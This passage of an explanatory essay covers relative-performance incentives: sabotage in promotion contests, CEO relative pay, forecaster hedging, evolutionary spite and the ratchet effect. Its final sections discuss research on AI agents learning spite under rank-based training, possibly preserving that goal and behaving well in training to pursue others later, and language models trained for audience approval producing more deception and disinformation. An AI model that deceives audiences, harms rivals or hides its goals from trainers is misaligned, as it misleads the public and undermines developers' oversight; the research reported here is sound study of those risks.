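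The same equations show when a contest is worth running. If sabotage is ten times as hard for workers as productive effort, it removes only a tenth of what they produce. Comparing workers still cancels out the luck they share, so an employer may reasonably accept some sabotage in return for a fairer measure when shared luck is large and workers have few ways to hurt each other.

### Which rivals attract sabotage

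When a contest has more than two contestants, the usual prediction is that the ablest rival suffers the most sabotage. Suppose three people compete for one promotion, and the weakest expects the strongest to come first. Harming the middle contestant would not help her, because the strongest would still beat her, so she can raise her own chance only by harming the strongest. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the idea to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of three-way shooting contests, in which the best shot may not be the most likely to survive because the other two aim at him first. Male satin bowerbirds, which build decorated structures to attract females and wreck those of their rivals, show a similar pattern. When a researcher added unusually many berries to some bowers, other males destroyed more of those bowers.

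Whom contestants sabotage depends on how the organiser distributes the prizes. If everyone except the person in last place receives the same reward, contestants gain more by sabotaging a weak rival than a strong one. Theorists have found other exceptions. In a contest between teams whose members depend on one another, damaging the weakest member can reduce the team's output most. In a knockout competition, the ablest player may want to help the weaker player in the other semi-final, to meet an easier opponent in the final.

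Sabotage also reduces effort when contestants expect it, an effect the one-round model above leaves out. If leaders attract attacks, contestants have a reason not to lead early, and the most talented may not enter. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a three-person laboratory contest in which participants who led before the final round were sabotaged more, and the prospect of this reduced effort in the earlier rounds. In one model, where being attacked hurts psychologically, contestants help rivals or damage their own results early on to avoid becoming targets.

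### Evidence from laboratory contests

Saboteurs hide what they do, so there are few reliable records from workplaces. Harbring and Irlenbusch therefore ran contests among 336 students for *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009). Students played in groups of one employer and three workers, which stayed together for 30 rounds. The employer chose a total wage bill and one of five prize spreads, from 0 to 192. The workers then chose how many units of effort and sabotage to supply, each at a cost, and one worker's sabotage lowered the output of both colleagues. For the same number of units, sabotage cost 3.5 times as much as effort, so the theory predicted that larger prizes would raise output.

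They did, but only slightly. In the main version of the experiment, the averages were as follows:

| | Fixed wages | Prize for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output per worker | 13.6 | 16.0 |

Each worker put in 13 more units of effort with the prize, but the additional sabotage by two colleagues destroyed 10.6 of them. Across this version and two variants, each extra point of prize spread increased effort by 0.110 and sabotage by 0.041, compared with predictions of 0.292 and 0.083. Participants also worked and sabotaged under fixed wages, when a worker interested only in money would have done neither.

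The students playing employers chose the prizes, so groups with large prizes may have differed from the rest in other ways. The published version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) reports only that effort and sabotage "are higher for higher wage spreads". The differences between versions of the experiment are better evidence of causation, because the researchers set them. Employers chose a prize about 85% of the time when sabotage was impossible, and 59% when it was possible. When the researchers called the activity "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral label, its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When they let the whole group exchange messages, sabotage fell to 4.4 and output more than doubled, and in nearly half of the rounds the employer paid a high fixed wage with no prize.

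Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied a subtler kind of sabotage using real work. They asked 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then counted and graded the rest of the group's envelopes, and a US Postal Service letter carrier did the same as an impartial check. Some groups earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others also had a $25 bonus for the most productive member. Under each scheme, pay depended either on the supervisor's assessment alone or on the assessments of the supervisor and all seven peers.

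When only the supervisor's assessment counted, the bonus raised production by about 1.1 envelopes per person, a borderline result. When peers' assessments also counted, production was about 2.5 envelopes lower than in the supervised contest, and lower than under simple piece rates. After adjusting for quality, peers in these groups credited one another with about two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. Nobody could damage an envelope, so production fell because of the workers' own decisions. Only 60% of those in the contest with peer assessment expected colleagues to report their output correctly, compared with 88% of all participants. Because the researchers controlled the pay scheme, this is good evidence that the chance of sabotage can discourage work, but the experiment used one short task and five groups for each scheme.

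Some people sabotage others even when they gain no money by it. In the supervised contest, peers marked one another down by almost one envelope even though their marks had no effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another experiment, by Gary Charness and colleagues, in which everyone received a fixed wage. Telling participants how they ranked made them work harder. When they could also pay to spoil others' results, some did so, and effort fell. A model in which people care only about prizes cannot explain this, but a desire to be ahead of others would.

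### Evidence from sport

Sport provides rare field data on sabotage, because referees record some of the harm that players do. For the 1995–96 season, the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while the players' abilities stayed the same. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared league matches with those that the same teams played in a competition whose rewards had not changed. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams fielded more attackers and more defenders after the change, and committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues add that scoring did not change overall. The comparison supports the view that the larger reward changed how teams played, but counting extra defenders as sabotage is debatable, since stopping the other side from scoring is part of football.

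From 2009, the rules of judo let a competitor commit one minor offence without a penalty, which reduced the penalty for sabotage but left the prize unchanged. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues compared the 2007 and 2009 world championships and found more of these offences under the new rule, as the model predicts for a lower k. Lower-ranked competitors committed more offences, and higher-ranked ones had more committed against them. The evidence on the effect of the penalty is weaker than in the football study, because it rests on two tournaments and other things may have changed between them.

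Contests between equals should produce the most effort and the most sabotage. In the equations above, g is the slope of G at zero, and with a normal distribution this slope is smaller when one contestant is far ahead. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, tested this with 19,635 British horse races from 2011 and 2012. In about 60% of them, better horses carried extra weight to even up the field. The stewards recorded 1,099 cases of interference, such as one jockey forcing another off his line, and Brown and Chowdhury separated deliberate cases from accidents. Interference was substantially more common in the handicap races, especially those where the betting odds pointed to a close finish. It also appeared to work, since jockeys who interfered finished on average 1.43 places higher than the odds implied.

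Most jockeys rode in both kinds of race, which allowed comparisons of the same person under different rules. However, racecourses use handicap races less for the best horses, so some of the difference may come from the type of race rather than the rules.

### Chief executives paid against their peers

*I don't need to improve my performance; I can just lower yours*, an article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that the use of relative pay for chief executives nearly tripled over two decades and that most large listed American companies now have it. The article gives the standard defence, that boards do not want to reward an executive for a boom or punish her for a recession.

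A chief executive who is judged against rivals can look better by hurting their companies through the market. Suppose a price cut costs her own firm $5 million in profit and costs the rival in her comparison group $12 million. Her shareholders are $5 million worse off, but her relative performance has improved by $7 million. Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, whose data showed boards judging chief executives by comparison, thought in 1990 that sabotage was unlikely at this level because chief executives seldom deal with one another, but a price cut can hurt a rival without any such contact.

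Bloomfield and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence that fear of sabotage deters boards from using relative pay. They studied illegal cartels, whose members agree on prices or output and so have less freedom to attack one another. If boards do fear sabotage, cartel members should use relative pay more than other firms. They were about 60% more likely to use it, and about 130% more likely in industries dominated by a few companies. There was no such difference for pay based on performance against a broad index such as the S&P 500, which no single firm can push down.

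The firms had chosen to join cartels, so the researchers also examined what happened when regulators broke the cartels up. In the year of a break-up, a company was about five times as likely as usual to remove relative pay from its chief executive's package. Regulators probably did not time their cases around pay decisions, so this supports the view that cartel membership affected pay. The sabotage explanation is less certain. Relative pay was associated with higher sales volumes and more advertising outside cartels but not inside them, which Bloomfield and colleagues call suggestive evidence.

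Other studies look for harmful acts directly. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, found that firms that tied pay to relative performance routinely published information that lowered the share prices of companies in their comparison group, sometimes naming those companies. The disclosures appeared to target the peers whose losses would most increase the chief executive's pay. The prices did not recover, which suggests that the information was accurate and therefore useful to investors, even if the executive's motive was selfish.

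In a study described in the ECGI article, firms hired significantly more employees, especially skilled and long-serving ones, from the companies they measured their chief executives against. This poaching increased immediately after a company joined the comparison group, and that company did not poach back. The timing and one-way movement suggest that a shared need for the same skills is not the whole explanation. But a board may add a rival to the group just as the firm starts moving into that rival's business, which would also lead the firm to recruit the rival's staff.

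Harming rival firms can also benefit the public. Customers gain from a price cut and employees gain from competing job offers, even if shareholders lose. Cartels protect relative pay from this kind of sabotage, but they do so by suppressing competition. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage can also do good in contests where the effort itself is wasteful, such as lobbying for a licence or flattering a superior, because it discourages that effort.

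### What limits sabotage

Penalties make sabotage less attractive, so it should fall when observers can identify and punish the culprit. Laboratory contestants also retaliate when they know who harmed them. The threat of retaliation deters some sabotage, but in one experiment retaliation provoked further retaliation and led to a destructive spiral.

The number of rivals matters because most sabotage hits one person at a time. As Kai Konrad argued in 2000, a contestant who works harder gains on everybody, whereas a contestant who harms one rival gains on that rival alone and does all the others a favour. The model above can show the size of this effect. Suppose n equal contestants compete for one prize, and each can spread a total amount of sabotage s over the others at a cost of ks²/2. Raising one's own output by a unit has the same effect on the ranking as lowering every rival's output by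 a unit, so lowering one rival's output is worth only 1/(n − 1) as much. This gives

s = e / (k(n − 1))
average net output of each contestant = e × (1 − 1/(k(n − 1)))

With k = 0.5, two contestants destroy twice what they make, three destroy all of it, and eleven destroy only a fifth.

The protection depends on each act of sabotage harming only one rival. A worker who withholds information from the whole office, or who damages a shared machine, harms all her rivals. In an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch where sabotage worked this way, the number of contestants did not affect how much they sabotaged each other. Field evidence on this is scarce.

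### Excessive risk when only the top ranks pay

Adding rivals may reduce sabotage, but it can encourage gambling. Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that the workers in their model cannot choose how variable their output is. Workers who can choose may gamble, as in the earlier example of a prize for beating a fixed rival.

Take the two methods from that example. The steady method produces 60 units on average with a standard deviation of 5, and the erratic one produces 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Now let the rivals' outputs vary too, and give a single prize to whoever produces most. If luck is normal and independent, one contestant's approximate chances of winning are:

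| Rivals | Steady method | Erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| One, using the steady method | 50% | 31% |
| Nine, all using the steady method | 10% | 19% |
| Nine, all using the erratic method | 5% | 10% |

The steady method is better against one steady rival, but a contestant facing nine has to beat the best of them, who produces about 67 on average. The erratic method reaches that level more often than the steady one, so each contestant has a reason to switch. Once all ten have switched, each has the same 10% chance of winning as before, but average output has fallen from 60 to 50. Anyone who returned to the steady method would halve her chance of winning.

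Whether this is a failure depends on what the organiser wants. A firm that needs output from all ten workers loses a sixth of that output. A sponsor who will use only the best of ten designs gains, because the best of ten erratic results averages about 81, compared with about 68 for the best of ten steady ones.

The problem is clearer in forecasting competitions, because their organisers want honest probabilities. Many score each forecast by its squared error. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, she minimises her expected error by reporting 70%, which gives an average of 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30. But suppose there is one question and one rival, and only the better score wins. The higher forecast then wins if the event happens and loses if it does not. If the rival is as likely to report more than 70% as less, and she learns nothing new about the event from his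 report, reporting 70% gives her a 50% chance of winning. Reporting 100% gives her a 70% chance, as long as the rival reports less than 100%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as their own score. They showed that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. People who judge probabilities well can then look overconfident, and anyone who takes their reports at face value will be overconfident too. A reader who knows about the incentive can correct for it.

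A forecaster who is ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose she leads by 0.1 points of squared error with one question left, believes the event has a 95% chance, and expects her rival to report 60%. If she reports 95%, she wins only if the event happens. If she reports 65%, she stays close enough to her rival to win whether or not it happens.

Such tactics do not always fade as the number of events grows and skill outweighs luck. Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than she believes, however many events there are. They also found that two contestants will report almost truthfully if they are uncertain enough about the outcomes and about which of them is the better forecaster.

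## Maximising the difference between one's own payoff and others'

A contestant who harms a rival to win a prize has an obvious motive. Harmful behaviour can also spread among animals or firms without such a motive, if those that do better than their neighbours multiply or attract imitators. An individual's behaviour then spreads if the individual does well or its neighbours do badly, just as the shop manager could widen the gap in either way.

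### Spiteful behaviour and the size of the population

In *Selfish and Spiteful Behaviour in an Evolutionary Model* (1970), the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal might ever accept a loss to inflict a larger one on a rival, and suggested calling such behaviour spite. Hamilton was asking about behaviour, but people can also be spiteful in the sense of wanting others to lose. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* distinguishes evolutionary from psychological spite, and describes spiteful acts as rare among animals but surprisingly common among humans.

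Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that the answer depends on the size of the population. Suppose one member of a population of N can pay a cost c to inflict a loss d on one other member. Her own payoff falls by c, and the average payoff of the other N − 1 members falls by d/(N − 1). She gains on them if

d / (N − 1) > c

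In a population of two, the harm only has to be larger than the cost. In a population of 11 it has to be more than ten times as large, and in a population of 1,001 more than a thousand times. The standard theory of evolution in games assumes an infinite population, where no finite harm to one individual is enough, so it predicts no spiteful behaviour. A larger population does not raise the harm required if one act harms everybody else at once, because the others' average payoff then falls by the full harm, d.

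Schaffer calls a strategy stable in a finite population if a single individual who departs from it cannot do better than the average of the others. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explains that the members of such a population behave as if each were maximising her own payoff minus the average payoff of everyone else. This happens even if nobody intends it, because individuals who get ahead of the rest replace them.

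Biologists disagree about whether this counts as spite. Under Hamilton's rule, a trait spreads when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the individual with the trait, B is the benefit to the recipient (negative for a harm), and R is how closely the two are related. If R is measured against the whole population, including the individual herself, everyone else has a relatedness of −1/(N − 1), and the rule reproduces the condition above. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, object that this version of C omits part of the harmful individual's benefit. When a rival has fewer surviving offspring, her own face less competition for places in the next generation, so more of them survive. Once the calculation includes these extra survivors, she has gained, and her behaviour is selfish. They argue that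 spite in the strict sense requires an animal to direct harm at those less closely related to it than others are.

The two sides predict the same behaviour but name it differently. Earlier biologists had suggested that animals might spitefully hold larger territories than they need in order to exclude others. Patel and colleagues reanalysed their model and found the same stable territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the cost of holding an extra unit and N is the population size. Doubling the population therefore halves the territory.

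### Comparison in pairs and the degree of spite

Harmful behaviour can also spread in a very large population if each individual's success depends on a comparison with only a few others. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models an infinite population whose members meet in pairs. After each meeting, the two compare their payoffs from it, and the one who earned less may switch to the other's strategy.

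Let G be the payoff matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is what a player using strategy i earns against a player using strategy j. Its transpose, G^T, swaps the rows and columns and so gives the opponent's earnings. Morgan and Steiglitz showed that the population evolves as the standard theory predicts for a different game, with the payoffs

G − bG^T

The number b, between 0 and 1, is the degree of spite. If b is 0, only a player's own earnings affect how well a strategy spreads. If b is 1, a loss to the opponent helps the strategy spread as much as an equal gain to the player. b describes how selection works, not what the players want.

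The same formula covers Schaffer's effect. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024) describes a result by Christian Hilbe for an infinite population that interacts and reproduces in random groups of N. Up to a constant factor, Hilbe's payoffs are G − G^T/(N − 1), so b equals 1/(N − 1), which is 1 in groups of two and 0.1 in groups of eleven.

Morgan and Steiglitz illustrated the model with the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals want a resource worth V. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by C. With V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, they simulated 1,000 animals at four degrees of spite. The average payoff is V/2 − Cx²/2, where x is the proportion of Hawks.

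| Degree of spite (b) | Hawks among 1,000 animals | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.10 |

A population of Doves would have averaged 0.2. At b = 0.2 the Hawks drive out the Doves, even though every animal ends up worse off than if the resource did not exist. Morgan and Steiglitz expect b to be small in nature, because an animal's survival usually depends on the whole population as well as on single encounters.

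A high degree of spite does not necessarily last when populations with different degrees compete. When Karev modelled this competition, the populations with no spite won in one version of the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone in that game eventually defects, and defectors who meet each other earn 1 − b under the modified payoffs, so the least spiteful population grows fastest. In another game, selection favoured no particular value of b. Dufwenberg and Güth (2000), in *Why do you hate me?*, found that spite may survive in small populations, or in markets where one firm's expansion makes its rivals cut back, but that evolution removes it where selfishness helps efficiency. In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) present a model in which spite can also persist in large populations if players treat their own kind better than others.

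### Two firms in one market

A market with two firms shows how relative success can reward a policy that is ruinous once everyone adopts it. Suppose the firms sell the same product. If they make Q units between them, the price is 120 − Q, and each unit costs 30 to make. A firm that makes q₁ units while its rival makes q₂ earns

(90 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

A firm that wants the highest profit should make (90 − q₂)/2 units. If both firms do this, each makes 30 units, the price is 60, and each earns 900.

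Now suppose one firm maximises the difference between its profit and its rival's. That difference is

(90 − q₁ − q₂)(q₁ − q₂) = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²)

The rival's output appears only in the second bracket, which the firm cannot change. The first bracket is largest at q₁ = 45, so the firm makes 45 units whatever its rival does. The possible outcomes are as follows, with the buyers' gain measured as what the product is worth to them minus what they pay:

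| Aims of the two firms | Outputs | Price | Profits | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, profit | 30 and 30 | 60 | 900 and 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Difference, profit | 45 and 22.5 | 52.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 | 2,278 | 3,797 |
| Difference, difference | 45 and 45 | 30 | 0 and 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

When a firm first raises its output from 30 to 45, while its rival still makes 30, its own profit falls from 900 to 675 and the rival's falls from 900 to 450. It has given up 225 to cost the rival 450, which fits Hamilton's description. If the rival cares about profit, it then cuts its output to 22.5. The aggressive firm's willingness to sacrifice profit has thus reduced the competition it faces, and it now earns 1,012.5, more than the original 900.

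No rival can earn more than a firm that makes 45 units, because a rival that makes q units earns (q − 45)² less. If owners, investors or managers copy whichever firm earned more, the policy of making 45 units therefore spreads, even though neither firm earns anything once both have adopted it.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this reasoning against Milton Friedman's conjecture that maximising profit sums up what a firm must do to survive. A firm that gives up profit to hurt its competitors lowers its own chance of survival, but it may still be more likely to survive than they are. The argument requires market power. A wheat farmer who grows more than the profit-maximising amount hurts only himself, because he does not noticeably lower the world price.

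The result also depends on whom the firms compare themselves with. Suppose firms in many separate markets like this one choose between the two aims. With payoffs G − bG^T, the proportion of firms that maximise the difference settles at 18% when b is 0, 45% when b is 0.25, and 100% when b is 0.5 or more. At b = 0, difference-maximisers do well against profit-maximisers but earn nothing against each other, which keeps them in the minority.

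Ireland studied firms that can choose any output and judge a new policy against the average of all other firms, including those in other markets. Applied to this example, his condition gives a stable output of 45 units per firm if there is one market, 33.75 if there are two and about 30.5 if there are ten. The outcome gets closer to ordinary profit-maximising as more firms are in other markets, where an aggressive firm cannot hurt them. Ireland also considered firms with fixed costs, which could make losses by competing for relative success. If other firms refuse to copy a policy that bankrupts the firm that introduced it, output stops rising once profits reach zero.

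### Buyers' gains and evidence from experiments

When each firm maximises its own profit minus its rival's, buyers gain 2,250 more than under ordinary profit-maximising and the firms together earn 1,800 less, a net gain of 450. Relative competition is therefore not always harmful overall. Buyers benefit here because a firm can hurt its rival only by selling more, which lowers the price. If the firms could destroy each other's warehouses, the rivalry would hurt buyers too.

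Laboratory markets give some support to the prediction. In theory, firms that copy the most successful firm end up selling at cost. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proves that this result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly, but in its experiments selling at cost was still a good prediction of what happened.

Imitation also protects the imitator from a clever opponent. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an experiment in which people played a two-firm market game against computers that followed various learning rules. On average, people easily beat every rule except the one that copied whichever player had earned more in the previous round. The paper also proves that in many such games, an opponent who knows exactly what the imitator will do can get ahead, over unlimited rounds, by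 no more than the largest payoff gap possible in a single round, because the imitator copies each profitable action as soon as it has worked. The exceptions are games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to some other action, so the opponent can keep beating the imitator indefinitely.

It is less clear whether people naturally try to maximise the difference. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) cites studies in which young children tended to maximise their own payoff even in games designed to reward the difference, while older children were better at telling which kind of game they were playing. The paper describes this evidence as not strong.

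### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player can also try to fix the ratio of the two payoffs. In one form of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate by giving up 1 point so that the other gains 3. If both cooperate, each gains 2, and if neither does, both get 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 3.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated game that force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They called them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give formulas for the whole family. Its extortionate members guarantee that

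opponent's payoff = χ × extortioner's payoff

where χ is a number between 0 and 1 that the extortioner chooses. If she chooses χ = 0.5, one strategy that works is:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 50% |
| Neither cooperated | 0% |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, she cooperates five times in seven. She then averages 2.29 per round and he averages 1.14. If he never cooperates, they both get 0. An opponent who only seeks a higher payoff will therefore learn to cooperate, and each time he raises his own payoff, hers rises by twice as much. She does better than the 2 she would get from full cooperation, but their combined payoff is 3.43 instead of 4.

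Two extortioners cannot both get twice as much as the other, so they stop cooperating and earn nothing. This makes extortion unsuccessful in all but very small populations. Suppose one unconditional cooperator and N − 1 extortioners all play each other. The cooperator averages 1.14. Each extortioner exploits him but gets nothing from the other extortioners, so she averages 2.29/(N − 1). She is ahead of him when N is 2, level when N is 3, and behind when N is 4, with 0.76. Stewart and Plotkin point out that extortioners are also vulnerable to players who reward cooperation and punish defection.

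Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies do best. With these strategies, either both players receive the full reward for cooperation or the generous player falls further short of it than her opponent. Let χ now be the opponent's shortfall as a fraction of hers. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists every alternative if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) in a population of N. This threshold is 0.8 for three players and about 0.51 for 100, so larger populations can sustain more generosity. In their simulation of 100 players who all began as extortioners, generous strategies took over.

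A generous player never earns more than her opponent, so she can at best draw in one of Morgan and Steiglitz's pairwise comparisons. But she succeeds when selection is based on each player's total earnings against everybody.

### Whether relative selection could make AI systems spiteful

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, apply similar reasoning to the training of AI systems. They define spite as a preference, held for its own sake, for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. One of their arguments has five premises:

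1. Developers may train several AI agents in a shared environment and select the one with the highest score.
2. An agent in that environment can improve its chance of coming first by lowering the other agents' scores.
3. Training of this kind may produce an agent that values harming others, because acting on that goal reliably leads to a high rank.
4. The agent may keep this goal after training, since agents generally try to preserve their preferences.
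5. A spiteful agent is more likely to enter destructive conflicts, because it minds the damage to the other side less and gets more satisfaction from winning. It may also cause harm that brings it no other benefit.

The premise about training methods depends on what developers do, and Macé and colleagues say they would like to know more about it. The argument applies only where the agents can interfere with each other. Relative scoring is already common, but it often compares outputs that cannot affect one another. GRPO, for example, scores a language model's answers to a question against each other, and no answer can lower another's reward.

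In such an environment, it follows arithmetically that harming others improves an agent's rank. As in contests for promotion, the incentive to harm rivals is strongest when an agent has few of them or can harm many with one act.

The step from harmful behaviour to a spiteful goal is the most doubtful. A firm that always makes 45 units wins every comparison without valuing anything. Similarly, an agent that harms its rivals during training might want them to suffer, might want to win, or might have learned a tactic that works in that environment. All three would behave alike in training, but in a new situation where harming others no longer raised the agent's score, only the spiteful agent would have a reason to continue.

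Macé and colleagues are unsure whether developers could influence this step predictably. They focus on cases where developers have already failed to give an AI the goals they intended, because reducing spite would matter most there. One possibility is that the motivations an AI acquires early in training shape its final goals. Developers would then have to predict which motivations a training method creates and how these combine into a lasting goal. The other possibility is that the final goal depends only on the training objective and the model's built-in tendencies. A less spiteful objective would then help only if the model carried its goal over to new situations as intended, rather than behaving well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Macé and colleagues are not confident that reducing spite in such systems is possible, but they do not think current knowledge rules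 it out. They continue to work on it partly because some measures, such as selecting on absolute performance, may take little effort.

Spite might also arise without selection by rank. An AI could learn it by imitating people who retaliate when they gain nothing from it, or by applying a useful habit of punishment too widely. Spite could also be useful as a commitment, because others give way to an agent that they believe will accept large losses in a conflict. The aggressive firm in the two-firm market gains this way when its rival cuts output. Spite is therefore hard to test for, since an agent that punishes others to deter future attacks may look the same as one that enjoys punishing them. A less spiteful AI might also receive worse offers from its competitors as a result, although Macé and colleagues expect that effect to be small.

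### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. The title refers to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander on competition that pushes everyone to give up something they value. They used two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three tasks were to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

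For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one. In the simpler method, El and Zou trained the model to write messages more like the one the majority preferred. In the other method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new cases per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. One of their examples of disinformation is a post that said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article reported at least 78 deaths.

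A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head comparisons, so a 7.5% gain means the audience preferred the trained model 57.5% of the time. The increases in harm are relative to rates that were often low.

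Some of the headline pairs also combine different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama under the simpler method, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama under text feedback. The election gain is Llama's, but the harms beside it are Qwen's. The results for text feedback alone are:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
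|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False posts among Qwen's social media posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. For Llama's sales pitches, the increase was only from about 23 to 27. Across both models, both methods and all five kinds of harm, 18 of the 20 measurements rose. The two that fell were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, where training made the model more popular and more accurate.

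El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of personal biographies. The trained models still won more often. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The increases in populism and misleading sales claims are therefore better supported than the others.

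They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and people chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive to real people as well as to the simulated audience. It does not show that people preferred the false claims, since GPT-4o detected none in most of the pitches. GPT-4o's detection was fairly reliable. On 20 examples of each kind of harm, it mostly agreed with human judges, but it missed some cases of harmful encouragement.

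### Competition or a persuadable audience

El and Zou attribute the harm to competition, but in training the audience chose between two messages from the same model, and neither message could make the other worse. Every experiment used two messages, so the results cannot separate the effect of having a rival from that of trying to please an audience. A direct test would train another copy of the model on an absolute measure, such as whether a customer who sees a single pitch would buy the product. If that copy became equally deceptive, having a rival would not be the cause.

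The audience is a plausible explanation because its members chose on the basis of the messages, and a false but attractive-sounding claim could win their approval without penalty. One trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. A customer who received the case might notice and complain, but the simulated customers never received anything. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information, which might reduce the problem.

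The results also don't show that the models had to deceive to win. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 57%, from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's social media posts gained support while becoming more accurate. A seller in a real market might still feel forced to use a deceptive model because its competitors do, but testing that would require several sellers who can respond to one another and lose customers.

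## Baselines the measured party can move

A shop manager with no rival to hurt can still make a baseline easier to beat by holding back sales or arguing for a low forecast. Factory owners, forest developers and AI systems that write code can do something similar when their own actions help set their baselines.

### Targets set from past results

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes setting future targets from current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning. A good result brings a reward now but a harder target later. The ratchet effect is the drop in effort that occurs when people expect the harder target.

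Suppose a company pays a manager $1 for every unit she sells above her target and deducts nothing if she misses it. Her shop can sell up to 110 units a year. The first year's target is 100, and the second year's target is whatever she sold in the first.

| Plan | First-year sales | Second-year sales | Total sales | First bonus | Second bonus | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell all she can | 110 | 110 | 220 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
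| Just meet the first target | 100 | 110 | 210 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Miss the first target | 90 | 110 | 200 | $0 | $20 | $20 |

She sells the least under the third plan but earns the most. If the company also deducted $1 for every sale below target, all three plans would pay $10, because the two bonuses would always add up to second-year sales minus 100. First-year sales would then earn her nothing over the two years, so she would have no financial reason to work for them.

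A company can weaken a salesperson's incentive to hold back sales by raising next year's target by only a fraction r of each extra sale. If she earns $1 for each unit above target, an extra sale in the first year adds $1 to that year's bonus and takes r dollars off the next, so it is worth 1 − r dollars over the two years. If she would need x²/20 dollars to make up for the effort of selling x units above 100, she sells 10(1 − r) extra units in the first year. That is 10 when the target is permanent (r = 0), 5 when r is 0.5 and none when r is 1. In the second year she sells 10 extra units in every case, because no later target depends on that year's sales.

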